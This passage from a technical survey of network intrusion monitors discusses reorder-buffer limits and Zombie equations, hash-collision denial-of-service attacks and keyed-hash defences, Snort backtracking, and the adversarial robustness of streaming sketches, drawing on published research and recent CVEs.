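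Restarting any device of this kind wipes out all its state at once. Operators restart monitors to install new settings or to recover memory that the program has failed to release. Afterwards, the device receives packets from connections that began before the restart, and it may be unable to interpret them. An earlier design, the TCP scrubber, would cut off all these connections because they appeared to have started without the usual opening exchange. Handley and colleagues treat restarts as a routine condition to design for, and I think any assessment of a stateful monitor should include a restart under load. One of their remedies removes a TCP option whose meaning the normaliser could not recover after a restart. They note that fast long-distance connections need this option to perform well, so some sites would prefer to keep it.

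### How much ordinary traffic needs

Before choosing limits for the reordering buffer, a designer needs to know how legitimate connections use it. The table covers the five sites that Dharmapurikar and Paxson measured, each with 3,000 to 50,000 computers. Its last column includes only connections with gaps.

| Recording | Largest buffer needed | Average | Connections with one gap at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
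| University, one subnet | 128 KB | 5.9 KB | 96% |
| University, sampled | 91 KB | 2.2 KB | 98% |
| Research laboratory, filtered | 68 KB | 3.1 KB | 96% |
| Research laboratory, all traffic | 253 KB | 13 KB | 97% |
| Supercomputer centre | 269 KB | 0.1 KB | 97% |
| Company with a congested link | 202 KB | 29 KB | 95% |
| Munich research network | 560 KB | 178 KB | 97% |

Less than 1 MB would have been enough at every site, and at least 95% of the connections with gaps never had more than one gap open at once. The two university recordings probably understate the need, because they come in five-minute pieces and omit connections that were already running or had not finished. The Munich recording lasted almost two hours and is less affected. Its average need is much higher, apparently because packets there were reordered more often, but its peak is still modest.

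Dharmapurikar and Paxson used these findings in designing their device. Each connection's 32-byte record has room for only one gap, in one direction, so the device drops any packet that would create another, and the sender has to resend it. This slows the connection but doesn't break it. Dropping packets at the first gap would save more memory, but first gaps are so common that this would slow many legitimate connections.

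They considered giving connections with several gaps a separate area of memory. A large area would waste memory that ordinary traffic rarely needs, and an adversary could easily fill a small one. There was also no obvious limit to set on the number of gaps. One connection in the recordings had 85 at once, because a web server had sent several hundred six-byte chunks, many of which were lost.

### Rules for a full buffer

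A buffer sized for ordinary traffic is easy to overwhelm, so Dharmapurikar and Paxson gave the device far more memory than such traffic needs and added rules about who may use that memory.

The first is a cap on how much each connection can store. Without it, a single connection could fill the entire buffer while the device waited for one missing packet. Almost all gaps in the recordings needed less than 100 KB, and about 95% needed less than 25 KB, the cap used in the paper's worked example.

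A cap per connection does little by itself, because one computer can open many connections. The device therefore limits the memory each outside host can use by allowing it only one connection with a gap at a time. If the same host creates a gap in another connection, the device drops the packet that would need storing. In the recordings, at most 0.5% of gaps overlapped with a gap on another connection of the same outside host, so the rule would seldom have affected anyone. The rule exempts computers inside the site, since a busy mail or web proxy may legitimately have several gaps open. Today it would probably be harsher on outsiders who share an Internet address with many other people.

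The host limit also relies on TCP's opening exchange being hard to complete from a false address. Memory exhaustion remains a problem where all hosts share a single buffer limit. *FRAGJAM*, published in August 2026, reports that outsiders can exhaust the shared buffer that Linux receivers use to reassemble fragments.

When the buffer is full, the device frees a block of memory, or *page*, chosen at random. If it followed a fixed rule, such as removing whatever has waited longest, an adversary who knew the rule might be able to make it always remove legitimate data first. With a random choice, a connection's chance of losing a page depends only on how many pages it holds. If ordinary connections hold 15 of a buffer's 262,144 pages, only about one eviction in 17,500 affects them.

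#### Asking the sender to try again

The initial design stored a copy of each out-of-order packet for analysis and forwarded the original immediately. If the device then evicted the copy, the receiver would have uninspected data that it could use as soon as the missing data arrived. To prevent this, the device would have to disconnect the two computers, even if the only cause was one late packet.

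Dharmapurikar and Paxson found a way to avoid most of these disconnections. When a TCP receiver gets a packet out of order, it repeats its last acknowledgement, and after three repeats the sender quickly resends the missing packet. One or two out-of-order packets don't trigger this, so the device can hold the first two without forwarding them and lose little speed. When a third arrives, the device forwards all three, keeps copies, and lets the receiver request the missing data as usual.

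This changes what eviction does:

- If the device holds one or two packets, the receiver has not seen them. The device discards them, and because no acknowledgement arrives, the sender sends them again. The device then gets another chance to inspect the data.
- If it holds three or more, it has already forwarded them, so it has to end the connection.

Between 85% and 97% of gaps in the recordings had fewer than three packets waiting. For most legitimate connections, then, eviction causes a delay. According to the paper, the rule would need to be reconsidered if senders began to respond differently to the first repeated acknowledgements.

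None of this applies to a monitor that only listens. In *TCP normalization and reassembly decision*, a post on a Bro forum, Shuai asked which of the rules Bro had adopted. Paxson replied that the paper was about devices in the path of the traffic and that none of its rules helps a passive monitor resist evasion. A passive monitor can still cap its memory, but the receiver already has the packets, so whatever the monitor evicts goes unchecked.

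### Measuring robustness in hosts

The rules force an adversary to use many computers, and Dharmapurikar and Paxson calculate how many. They call the results *Zombie equations*, after the slang term for a computer that somebody else has taken over. The equations use these quantities, with some of the paper's symbols simplified:

- *M* is the size of the buffer, *g* the size of a page, and *P* = *M*/*g* the number of pages.
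- *m* is the memory that ordinary connections are using, and *p* = *m*/*g* is the same amount in pages.
- *T* is the largest number of pages that one connection may hold.
- *C* is the number of hostile connections. Because of the host limit, it is also the number of hostile hosts.
- *r* is the rate at which each of them sends data.
- *b* is the total number of evictions per second, and *e* is the number that hit ordinary connections.
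- *E* is the number of ordinary connections that the device cuts off per second.

Nothing goes wrong as long as everybody's pages fit. The hostile hosts can hold at most *C* × *T* pages, so the device evicts nothing if

*C* ≤ (*P* − *p*)/*T*.

With 512 MB of memory and 2 KB pages, *P* is 262,144 pages. Ordinary connections together use 30 KB, or 15 pages, and the 25 KB cap limits each connection to at most 13 pages. The threshold is therefore (262,144 − 15)/13, or about 20,000 hostile hosts. With fewer than that, no ordinary connection within the cap loses stored data, however fast the hostile hosts send.

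#### Beyond the threshold

Once the buffer is full, the monitor evicts ordinary pages in proportion to their share of the buffer, so *e* = *bp*/*P*. *b* depends on whether the hostile connections hold few enough packets to survive an eviction.

With at least (*P* − *p*)/2 hosts, about 131,000 in this example, two pages each are enough to fill the buffer. An eviction then costs a hostile host only one page, and every new page causes another eviction. The hosts together send *rC*/*g* pages a second, so *b* = *rC*/*g*. Substituting this and solving for *C* gives the first Zombie equation:

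*C* = (*P*/*p*) × (*eg*/*r*).

With fewer hosts, each has to hold three or more pages to keep the buffer full. Evicting one page now ends the whole connection and frees all its pages. If each hostile connection holds *k* pages, the next *k* − 1 pages fit without any eviction, so evictions occur only once for every *k* new pages. Since *k* = (*P* − *p*)/*C*, this makes *b* = *rC*²/((*P* − *p*)*g*). When ordinary traffic uses only a small part of the buffer, the result simplifies to the second Zombie equation:

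*C* = *M* × √(*e*/(*rm*)).

In this range, doubling the number of hosts quadruples the damage, because they send twice as much and each needs to hold only half as many pages. Above 131,000 hosts, doubling the number only doubles the damage.

Most evictions cause a resend rather than a disconnection. Because at least 85% of gaps have fewer than three packets waiting, *E* is at most 0.15*e*. With random eviction alone, every eviction would have to end a connection, causing more than six times as many disconnections for the same number of evictions. That policy would also have no safe threshold, since nothing would limit how much each connection could store.

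Dharmapurikar and Paxson read from a graph of these results that an adversary would need more than 100,000 hosts, each sending 10 megabits a second, to cut off more than 100 ordinary connections a second. Their second equation gives a lower figure of about 70,000 hosts (*C*) when *E* = 100, which makes *e* about 667, and 30 KB of a 512 MB buffer is in ordinary use. An assessor should probably use the lower figure.

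The result also depends on the site. At Munich, where ordinary traffic fills about 180 KB of the buffer on average, the safe threshold hardly changes, but by the second equation an attacker needs only about 29,000 hosts to do the same damage. More of the buffer holds legitimate data there, so random evictions remove it more often.

The equations express robustness as a number that buyers can compare and designers can improve. Both the safe threshold and the second equation's result grow in proportion to memory. With 64 GB and the same cap, the threshold would be about 2.6 million hosts.

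That calculation overstates what a modern device can withstand, because faster connections need a larger cap. If a gap stays open for a hundredth of a second on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, 1.25 MB arrives behind it. If the cap had to allow for that, 64 GB would be enough for only about 55,000 hosts. The rules still make sense for current networks, but the 2005 limits need fresh measurements.

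### Holding less in the first place

The equations cover only data that arrives out of order, but a normaliser that checks resent data also has to remember packets that arrived in order. The first copy of a packet may have been lost after passing through, so the normaliser has to let the repeat through and make sure that its contents match the first copy. The obvious way to do this is to keep every byte until the receiver acknowledges it.

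A monitor that holds data until it is acknowledged needs a lot of memory on a fast link. If the link carries 10 gigabits a second and acknowledgements take a tenth of a second to return, the monitor holds about 125 MB at any moment.

#### Keeping hashes instead of data

Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008), in *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization*, reduce this by storing a hash of each packet's data, a short value calculated from the contents. When the packet arrives again, the normaliser hashes its data again and compares the two values. Different data would almost certainly produce a different hash.

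Checking a resent packet against a stored hash of the original fails when the sender divides the data differently the second time. Suppose the original packet covered bytes 1 to 1,000 and the repeat covers bytes 501 to 1,500. The stored hash was computed over all of the first range, so it cannot be used to check bytes 501 to 1,000 alone. In the traffic that Vutukuru and colleagues examined, 20–30% of resent packets did not line up with the originals, so a normaliser could neither ignore them nor treat them all as hostile.

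Vutukuru and colleagues' design, RoboNorm, also stores only hashes but can detect every inconsistent repeat, including those that do not line up with the original packets. It uses between a tenth and a hundredth of the memory that full copies need, or roughly 1–12 MB for the link in the example above. They also designed it to withstand attempts to exhaust its resources.

#### Reassembling only suspicious connections

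Varghese and colleagues save memory by not reassembling most connections. Their system, Split-Detect, looks for *signatures*, fixed strings of bytes that identify known attacks. A fast part examines all traffic, and a slow part fully reassembles a small share of it.

The fast part cuts each signature into equal pieces and searches individual packets for any of them. A 30-byte signature might become five pieces of six bytes. If a packet contains a complete piece, the system sends the connection to the slow part. To avoid this, a sender would have to split every piece across packets, which produces unusually small packets. The fast part therefore counts small packets that arrive close together or out of order, and diverts a connection when the count gets too high. It also sends copies of earlier small packets to the slow part so that they are available when reassembly begins.

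Under certain assumptions, Varghese and colleagues prove that no arrangement of packets can get a complete signature past both parts. In most of their recordings, the fast part had to track 5–8% of connections, and the slow part received 3–12% of the data. Tracking 5% of a million connections at 150 bits each takes less than 1 MB of memory, which fits on a single chip. On a small laboratory network, the fast part had to track about 21% of connections, although only 3% of the data went to the slow part.

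If the fast part runs out of memory, it sends every further connection that produces a small packet to the slow part. This preserves detection as long as the slow part has capacity, but an adversary could overload it by making many connections look suspicious. The measurements used ordinary traffic, and the simulations did not search for actual signatures. They therefore do not show how much hostile traffic the slow part could handle, and there is no counterpart here to the Zombie equations.

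The proof also depends on assumptions that limit its use:

- Receivers must refuse overlapping data that conflicts, which requires a change to their operating systems.
- The system must accept a near match, with the first and last pieces of the signature missing, as a detection.
- Signatures must be exact strings or patterns of a fixed length.

Varghese and colleagues thought further work could relax the last two, but that the change to receivers was probably unavoidable. They argued that this change was easy to implement and that adopting it in Windows and Linux would protect the two most common targets of attack, but conceded that such changes are hard to popularise. Almost twenty years later, Aubard and colleagues found that Windows and Linux still resolve conflicting TCP data by keeping one version or the other. Split-Detect's guarantee therefore does not hold for the receivers that most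 sites have.

RoboNorm is easier to deploy than Split-Detect because it requires no changes to receivers or signatures. It still has to store a hash for every unacknowledged packet, whereas Split-Detect's fast part stores nothing about a connection until a small packet arrives on it. For a site that cannot change its receivers, hashing is the more practical way to save memory. Split-Detect's combination of fast and slow parts may still be useful as a filter in front of a full normaliser, provided the operator measures how much traffic the slow part can handle when an adversary chooses that traffic.

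## Lookup tables and searches with a bad worst case

A monitor with plenty of free memory can still lose events if its searches take too long. For each packet, it has to look up the connection among perhaps a million, and it may also have to search the packet's contents for the patterns in its rules. Both searches are usually quick, but some common methods are thousands of times slower on unfavourable input, and outsiders choose much of the monitor's input.

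### How a hash table finds a record

Many monitors store their records in a *hash table*, which works like this:

1. The monitor takes whatever identifies the record, such as a file's path or a connection's addresses and port numbers.
2. A hash function turns this identifier into a number.
3. The monitor divides the number by the number of *buckets* in the table, and the remainder tells it which bucket to use.
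4. Each bucket has a list of records, called a *chain*. The monitor compares the identifier with each record in the chain until it finds a match. If there is none, it adds a new record.

The method is fast because chains are normally short. When the table gets too full, the program moves its entries to one with more buckets.

Suppose a monitor inserts 10,000 items into a table with 10,000 buckets. If they spread evenly, each insertion takes about one comparison at most, or 10,000 in total. If they all land in the same bucket, the first item needs no comparisons, the second needs one, and the last needs 9,999. The total is

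0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9,999 = 49,995,000,

or about 50 million. The records take up the same amount of memory in both cases. Twice as many items would need twice as many comparisons in the good case and four times as many in the bad one, which is why computer scientists call the bad case *quadratic*.

Items almost never all land in the same bucket by chance. With *b* buckets, the probability that *n* random items all share one is (1/*b*)^(*n* − 1), which is already one in 100 million for three items and 10,000 buckets. Programmers can reasonably ignore those odds when nobody is choosing the identifiers. But if the hash function is fixed and public, anyone can work out which bucket an item will go into.

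### From lost time to lost events

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) tested Bro, whose hash function was then simple and predictable. On their machine, Bro normally processed about 1,200 connection requests a second, but only 24 when all the records fell into one hash chain. An attacker could exploit this with less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides, and after six minutes Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

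In the queue arithmetic, this lowers the collector's reading speed. If 240 requests arrive each second, a monitor that can read 1,200 per second uses a fifth of its capacity, but one that can read only 24 loses 90% of the requests once its buffer is full.

In a test on recorded packets, Bro took 44.5 minutes to process some 65,000 requests that shared a hash chain, and less than a minute to process the same number of random ones. Hash table operations took all but about 43 seconds of the 44.5 minutes. Memory was not the bottleneck, because Bro used about 500 bytes for each request in the shared chain, so even 130,000 of them would take only about 65 MB of the machine's 768 MB.

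Bro lost packets in bursts. It fell behind until the operating system's buffer was full, then lost almost every new packet while it worked through the backlog. Once it caught up, the cycle began again with a longer chain. An average loss of 71% can therefore include periods when the monitor receives almost nothing.

Enlarging the table made things worse, because Bro reinserted each record using its normal routine, which compares a new item with the rest of its chain to rule out duplicates. With about 65,000 records in one chain, this took 20 minutes. The old table had no duplicates, so Bro could have skipped the comparisons.

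The fifty-fold drop in processing speed is more useful than the absolute figures, because the test machine was slow even for 2003. Crosby and Wallach point out that an ordinary flood of 400 kilobits a second would have overloaded it anyway.

### Making the buckets unpredictable

Crosby and Wallach recommended *universal hashing*, which Carter and Wegman had introduced in 1979. The program has a whole family of hash functions and picks one at random when it starts. A secret number, the *key*, determines which one. The family is universal if, for any two different identifiers *x* and *y*,

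P[*h*(*x*) = *h*(*y*)] ≤ *ε*,

where the probability is over the random choice of key and *ε* is small, ideally about one divided by the number of buckets.

This gives a guarantee for any set of items the adversary chooses without knowing the key. Ten thousand items form 49,995,000 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a bucket, about 5,000 pairs will share one on average, so the adversary can expect to cause about 5,000 comparisons instead of 50 million.

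One such family multiplies each part of the identifier by its own secret number and adds up the results:

*h*(*x*) = (*c* + *k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ + …) mod *p*,

where *p* is a large prime and the key consists of *c* and the *k*s. With data that had to come from main memory, a fast version of this hashed 33 MB a second, against 50 MB for the kind of very simple function that designers used when speed mattered most. Hashing is only part of a monitor's work, so the overall slowdown would be smaller.

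#### Keyed hashes that withstand observation

The guarantee fails if the adversary can learn where earlier items went. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) argue in *SipHash* that programs often reveal this. For example, a lookup takes slightly longer when two items share a bucket, and some programs list their entries in hash order. The formula above is linear, so a moderate number of such observations can be enough to reconstruct the part of the key that matters.

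Their alternative is a *keyed hash* designed as a pseudorandom function. Someone without the key should be unable to tell its outputs from random numbers, even after seeing the outputs for inputs they chose. Knowing where the first thousand items went then doesn't help anyone predict where the next will go.

SipHash combines a 128-bit key with four 64-bit words. It processes the identifier eight bytes at a time, scrambling the words with additions, rotations and exclusive-or operations. On a 3.6 GHz processor, hashing 16 bytes took 141 cycles, or about 40 nanoseconds. Two fast hash functions without this protection took 82 and 126 cycles, and MD5, an older cryptographic hash, took 600. At Munich's average traffic, one SipHash lookup per packet would use less than 0.2% of one core's time on such a processor.

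An adversary who can tell when items collide can still collect collisions by trial and error. In a table with *ℓ* buckets, it takes about √*ℓ* attempts to find the first two items that share a bucket, and about *ℓ* more to find each further item for that bucket. With 10,000 buckets, finding 10,000 colliding items would take about 100 million attempts. If the hash function were predictable, the adversary could work out the colliding items beforehand and send only those 10,000.

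SipHash is probably a better choice than universal hashing for most monitors. Universal hashing is backed by a mathematical proof, but the proof assumes that the adversary gets no feedback, which few monitors can ensure. Confidence in SipHash rests on cryptographers having failed to break it.

#### If the key leaks

Both methods depend on the key staying secret. Anyone who obtains it can work out in advance which identifiers share a bucket, so the 10,000 items can again require 50 million comparisons. Operators may not notice the leak before an attack, because ordinary traffic still spreads evenly across the buckets.

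If a keyed hash function is weak, its outputs can reveal the key. Two versions of Python released in April 2012 offered randomised hashing as protection against deliberate collisions, but Aumasson and Bernstein found that two outputs were enough to recover the 128-bit key.

They recommend that a program read its key from the operating system's cryptographic random-number generator at startup. SipHash keys are small enough for every table to have its own, which limits the damage if one leaks. A monitor could also replace a suspect key while running, but it would have to reinsert every record in that table, and it might miss some events during the pause.

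### Defences that need no secret

A *balanced tree* keeps items in sorted order and rearranges itself as they arrive, so a search never goes through many levels. A red-black tree, a common type, needs at most about 2 log₂ *n* comparisons to find one of *n* items. For 10,000 items that is about 27, whatever the input and however much the adversary knows. But ordinary lookups usually take more comparisons than in a well-spread hash table.

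The simplest protection is a cap on work per event. In 1999, Bernstein's dnscache, which stores website addresses, already stopped searching a chain after 100 entries and treated the item as missing. This is harmless in a cache because the program can request the address again, but a monitor usually has no other copy of its state. In the confidential-file example, a search that stops too early might miss the file's label, and the monitor would let the file out.

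The table compares the work needed to insert 10,000 items chosen by an adversary. Each data structure that uses buckets has 10,000 of them.

| Method | Comparisons | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, public hash function | about 50 million | none |
| Universal hashing | about 5,000 on average | key secret, and no feedback about collisions |
| SipHash | about 5,000 on average | key secret, and no large-scale trial and error |
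| Red-black tree | at most about 270,000 | none |
| Cap of 100 entries per search | at most 1 million | the monitor can tolerate missing records |

Limiting a table's size can help too, but it does not always keep processing time low. The Apache web server accepts at most 100 header fields in a request by default, and quadratic work on 100 items is negligible. But Crosby and Wallach cite a finding by Florian Weimer that outsiders could overload a four-processor server through a size-limited table in Linux. A monitor may search even a short chain very often, so designers need to multiply the longest possible search by the number of events per second.

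### Searching the contents of a packet

Pattern matching has a similar weakness. A rule in Snort is a sequence of conditions, and each can start its search where the previous one matched. Suppose a rule looks for "confidential", then a project's name somewhere after it, then a client's name after that. If Snort does not find the client's name, it cannot reject the packet until it has gone back and tried the other occurrences of the earlier words, because one of them might lead to a match. This is called *backtracking*.

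If a document contains "confidential" 10 times and then the project's name 10 times, Snort searches for the client's name 100 times before it determines that the rule doesn't match. Each further condition can multiply the work again, so for a packet of *n* bytes and a rule with *k* such conditions, the time can grow in proportion to *n*^*k*.

Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, fixed this by making Snort store intermediate results, a technique called *memoization*. Whether the remaining conditions match depends only on the packet and the position where the search starts, so Snort records each pair of condition and position that it tries. If a pair comes up again, Snort skips it, because the search would have ended if the first attempt had succeeded.

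In the example, this reduces the 100 searches for the client's name to 10, one for each place where the project's name occurs. A further refinement reduces them to one, because if the client's name does not appear after the first of these places, it cannot appear after a later one. Neither change affects which packets match the rule.

With memoization, Snort tries each condition at most *n* times, and each attempt reads at most *n* bytes. The total work is therefore at most proportional to *kn*², compared with *n*^*k* before. This is still quadratic in the length of the packet, but for a rule with four conditions the bound falls from order *n*⁴ to order *n*².

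The record needs one bit per position for every condition except the first. A rule with 10 conditions and a 64 KB block of data would need about 74 KB. Snort sets this memory aside in advance, so hostile packets cannot make it grow. Snort's total memory use rose by less than 0.1%.

#### Results on live traffic

About 8% of Snort's roughly 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. In the worst case Smith and colleagues measured, Snort took 1.5 million times as long per gigabyte as on average traffic. With memoization and its refinements, the slowest case took about 8.5 times as long as average.

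They also sent 300 copies of a known intrusion through a network that Snort was monitoring. Snort detected all 300 under normal conditions. In the most severe tests, other packets forced it into heavy backtracking and it detected none. An operator would have seen little sign of trouble beyond high processor use and an occasional unrelated warning. The version with memoization detected all 300 under the same conditions. Snort's developers confirmed the problem and adopted the solution.

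Some earlier monitors watched for unusually slow processing and then abandoned the task, lowered its priority or restarted the program. Smith and colleagues object that this produces regular gaps in detection. A time limit per packet still seems worth having as a backstop, because nobody can be sure of having found every slow case. But the monitor should record each packet it abandons, since otherwise nobody will know which packets went unchecked.

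#### Trading time for memory

A matcher can avoid backtracking by using a deterministic automaton, which reads each byte once and moves to the next state. However, an automaton that combines many rules can need exponentially more memory than separate automata for each rule. Some monitors save memory by building each state only when the traffic requires it. Smith and colleagues warn that an adversary might be able to force such a monitor to build a new state for almost every byte, which would slow it down and could still exhaust its memory.

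*Robust and Fast Pattern Matching for Intrusion Detection* (2010) describes a conflict in the design of rule languages, where more expressive rules describe attacks more precisely but often make processing time harder to predict. A single rule combined with a backtracking matcher could slow a monitor to nearly one packet a second. Assessors should therefore test both the program and the rules a site uses, including any its staff wrote.

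### Languages and monitoring tools in 2025 and 2026

Randomly keyed hashing is now the standard defence, but some recent software has still shipped with missing or fixed keys. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers using Google's V8 engine, a configuration gap left the constants of V8's new hash function fixed. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-27209*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, outsiders could then produce many collisions without knowing the seed, the random value meant to make the hashes unpredictable. Node.js went back to a seeded hash in July 2025, and newer versions generate the constants randomly.

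*Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes a second gap, which Node.js closed in March 2026. V8 used no key when hashing short strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234". V8 saves time by recovering the number from its hash, so the replacement had to be reversible, which ruled out SipHash. The new function scrambles the number in three rounds, each with a secret multiplier. With only two rounds, some multipliers mixed the bits poorly. Four benchmark suites showed no measurable slowdown.

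This function gives weaker protection than SipHash is designed to give. Cheung assumes that outsiders cannot see the hash values and that network delays are too irregular for them to infer much from timing. These assumptions are reasonable for a web server with remote users, but less so for a monitor that runs on the same machine as the programs it observes, since those programs may be able to measure time much more precisely.

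Suricata has had the same kind of flaw in the table it uses to track files that arrive in separate ranges of bytes. GCVE's *CVE-2024-47188* (2024) reports that the program never set the table's random seed, so an outsider could force a lot of data into one bucket. NVD's *CVE-2024-47187* reports that the omission also affected the lists of known items that operators load to compare with traffic. Version 7.0.7 fixed both.

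More recent flaws in Suricata cause quadratic processing time in other parts of the program. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22263* (2026) describes one in reading web headers spread over several packets. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31933* (2026) describes another in inspecting reassembled streams, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31932* (2026) describes a third in storing data from Kerberos, a login protocol. Quadratic time often arises when a program starts again from the beginning each time another piece of data arrives. If the data comes in 1,000 pieces, the program processes 500,500 pieces in total instead of 1,000. It can avoid this by recording where it stopped, much as Snort records failed searches.

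Suricata (2026) fixed six flaws in its March releases, including the stream and Kerberos flaws, and rated one critical and five high. A later notice lists 14 more flaws of various kinds and attributes the unusually large number to AI-assisted analysis. Six of the 14 are rated high, which covers possible loss of visibility or availability in features that are on by default. The program has not necessarily become less safe, since many of these flaws may have been there for years. But more reports make it riskier to put off updates, and Suricata has ended support for its version 7 series.

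## Small-memory summaries when the input reacts to the output

A lookup table needs a record for everything the monitor tracks, however good its hash function. When there are too many records to store, the monitor can keep a summary instead. Some summaries need only a few kilobytes, however long the stream gets. Most of these rely on random choices, and their guarantees usually assume that the stream does not depend on those choices. A monitor that blocks or slows traffic based on its own estimates can break that assumption.

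### Why an exact record needs so much memory

A monitor with *S* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*S* states. Suppose it has to record exactly which of *n* possible items it has seen. There are 2^*n* possible sets of items, so if *S* is smaller than *n*, at least two sets leave the monitor with identical memory. Some item belongs to only one of these sets. When asked whether that item has appeared, the monitor gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

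There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so an exact record of which ones have contacted a site takes 4.3 billion bits, or 537 MB. If the designer knows that no more than a million will ever contact it, about 13.5 bits per address are enough, or 1.7 MB in total, because there are fewer possible sets of addresses to distinguish. Better compression cannot get around these limits, because each possible set needs its own memory state. But outsiders influence how many addresses appear, so the one-million maximum may not hold.

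A monitor with less memory can give only approximate answers to narrower questions, such as how many different addresses there were, or whether a few of them sent most of the traffic. Such answers don't help with the confidential-file rule, which depends on the exact label of a particular file.

### Sampling

The simplest summary is a random sample. In *Bernoulli sampling*, the monitor keeps each event with the same fixed probability. In *reservoir sampling*, it keeps the first *k* events, then stores each later event, the *t*-th, with probability *k*/*t*, replacing a stored event chosen at random. A reservoir suits a monitor with fixed memory because the reservoir never holds more than *k* events.

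The sample size depends on the accuracy the designer wants and hardly at all on the length of the stream. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give a bound for Bernoulli sampling. To estimate the share of events in one category to within *ε*, with a probability of error of at most *δ*, an average sample of

10 ln(4/*δ*)/*ε*²

events is enough. For an error of five percentage points and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 24,000 events, whether the stream contains a million events or a trillion.

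This holds even if the sender of each event knows which earlier events are in the sample. The sampler makes a fresh random draw only after an event has arrived, so the sender cannot predict whether the monitor will keep it. The proof tracks the difference between the category's scaled-up count in the sample and its true count. Whatever the sender does, each event changes this difference by zero on average, so the difference is unlikely to grow large.

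The bound covers one category chosen in advance, but an adversary who watches the sample can target whichever category it represents badly. A monitor that must be right about many categories at once needs a smaller chance of error for each. Suppose events carry 32-bit numbers and the monitor must estimate the share of events in every possible range. There are about 2⁶³ ranges, and dividing the 1% chance of error among them increases the sample to about 200,000 events, roughly eight times as many.

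If the values can have unlimited precision, an adversary who sees the sample can defeat a sample of any size. Woodruff and Zhou describe a result by Ben-Eliezer and Yogev in which the adversary makes the sample consist of exactly the smallest values in the stream, so its median is useless as an estimate of the stream's median. Rounding values before sampling therefore makes a sample more robust, as well as smaller.

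Sampling works badly for rules about particular events. A monitor that samples 1% of events would keep both the read and the send of the confidential file only about once in 10,000 cases.

### A sketch made of random signs

A *sketch* is a small randomised summary used to estimate answers to questions about a long stream. Unlike a sample, it usually incorporates every event, but it merges them so that nobody can recover them individually.

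Suppose a monitor wants to know whether traffic is concentrated on a few sources. A useful measure is the sum of the squares of the packet counts,

*F*₂ = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ²,

where *x*ᵢ is the number of packets from source *i*. If 1,000 sources send 1,000 packets each, *F*₂ is one billion. If one source sends all million packets, it is 1,000 billion. Calculating *F*₂ exactly would take a counter for every source.

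Alon, Matias and Szegedy found in the 1990s that a single counter can estimate the sum of the squared packet counts, *x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ², where *x*ᵢ is the number of packets from source *i*. The monitor assigns each source a random sign *s*ᵢ, either +1 or −1, and adds *s*ᵢ to the counter whenever a packet from source *i* arrives. The counter therefore contains *c* = *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*x*ₙ, and *c*² is the estimate.

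With three sources that sent 3, 2 and 1 packets, *F*₂ is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Depending on the signs, the counter ends at ±6, ±4, ±2 or 0. Its square is equally likely to be 36, 16, 4 or 0, and the average of these is 14. The average always equals *F*₂ because squaring *c* produces every *x*ᵢ² plus cross terms such as 2*s*₁*s*₂*x*₁*x*₂. The product *s*₁*s*₂ is as often −1 as +1, so the cross terms average to zero.

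One counter is unreliable, since it could have given 0 or 36 here, so the monitor keeps several with independent signs and averages their squares. The number of counters it needs for a relative error of *ε* is proportional to 1/*ε*². With 200 counters, the typical error is at most about 10%, and at eight bytes each they take 1.6 KB. The monitor can calculate the signs from a short random seed instead of storing them.

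The sketch can also handle removals. When an item leaves the monitor's set, such as a connection that closes, the monitor subtracts the sign instead of adding it. Sketches like this, in which each counter is a fixed weighted sum of the item counts, are called *linear*.

### When the stream depends on the signs

The cross terms average out only if the packet counts don't depend on the signs. Suppose 1,000 sources send one packet each, and all of them have a positive sign. The counter reaches 1,000 and the estimate is one million, but the true *F*₂ is 1,000. This would practically never happen by chance, but it can happen if the choice of sources depends on the signs.

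Outsiders can learn about the signs without reading the monitor's memory. Every estimate is calculated from the signs, so it reveals a little about them, and this information accumulates over many rounds. Woodruff and Zhou show that visible estimates are enough to make the sign sketch fail, even when items can only be added. A keyed hash makes the signs unpredictable at first, but it doesn't prevent this failure because the estimates still leak information about the signs.

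An output can also be an action. In an example from Woodruff and Zhou, an Internet provider uses a sketch to detect anomalies, and its system responds by rerouting traffic or limiting the rate of some addresses. An adversary who notices a new limit has learned something about the estimate and can spread the traffic differently. Input can depend on earlier outputs without any hostile intent, as when a database user refines each query based on the last answer.

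Researchers distinguish three settings:

- With *fixed input*, the stream may be as awkward as anyone likes, but it does not depend on the sketch's random choices. Classical guarantees cover this case.
- With *adaptive input*, the adversary sees every output and may choose each event in the light of all previous ones. A summary is *adversarially robust* if its answers remain accurate throughout, with high probability.
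- With a *visible state*, the adversary also sees the contents of the memory and the random choices, including any new ones after each event.

It is appropriate to assume that the input reacts to the monitor's output when the monitor's memory is isolated from the programs it observes. If the monitor shares its sketch with many machines, or stores it where users can read it, it is realistic to assume that whoever controls the input can also see the monitor's state.

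### Switching between copies

Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram, Woodruff and Yogev introduced the adaptive setting for streams, together with a general repair that Woodruff and Zhou call *sketch switching*:

1. The monitor starts several copies of a sketch, each with its own random choices, and updates all of them with every event.
2. It publishes an estimate and compares it with the current estimate of one copy, the active one.
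3. As long as the two are close, it keeps publishing exactly the same number.
4. When they differ too much, it publishes the active copy's estimate, retires that copy and makes the next one active.

While the published number stays the same, the adversary learns almost nothing about the active copy. For any strategy, the events the adversary would send while the number is unchanged don't depend on that copy's random choices, so the classical guarantee for fixed input applies to the copy. The monitor stops using the copy once its estimate is published.

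The monitor needs one copy for each time the published number has to change. If a total can only grow, it needs few copies. Going from 1 to one billion takes about 30 doublings (2³⁰ is 1.07 billion), so about 30 copies suffice for an estimate within a factor of about two. The general theorem allows for more error in the copies, and its constants would give about 155. For an error of 10%, the simple calculation gives about 217 copies, because the total can grow by 10% that many times.

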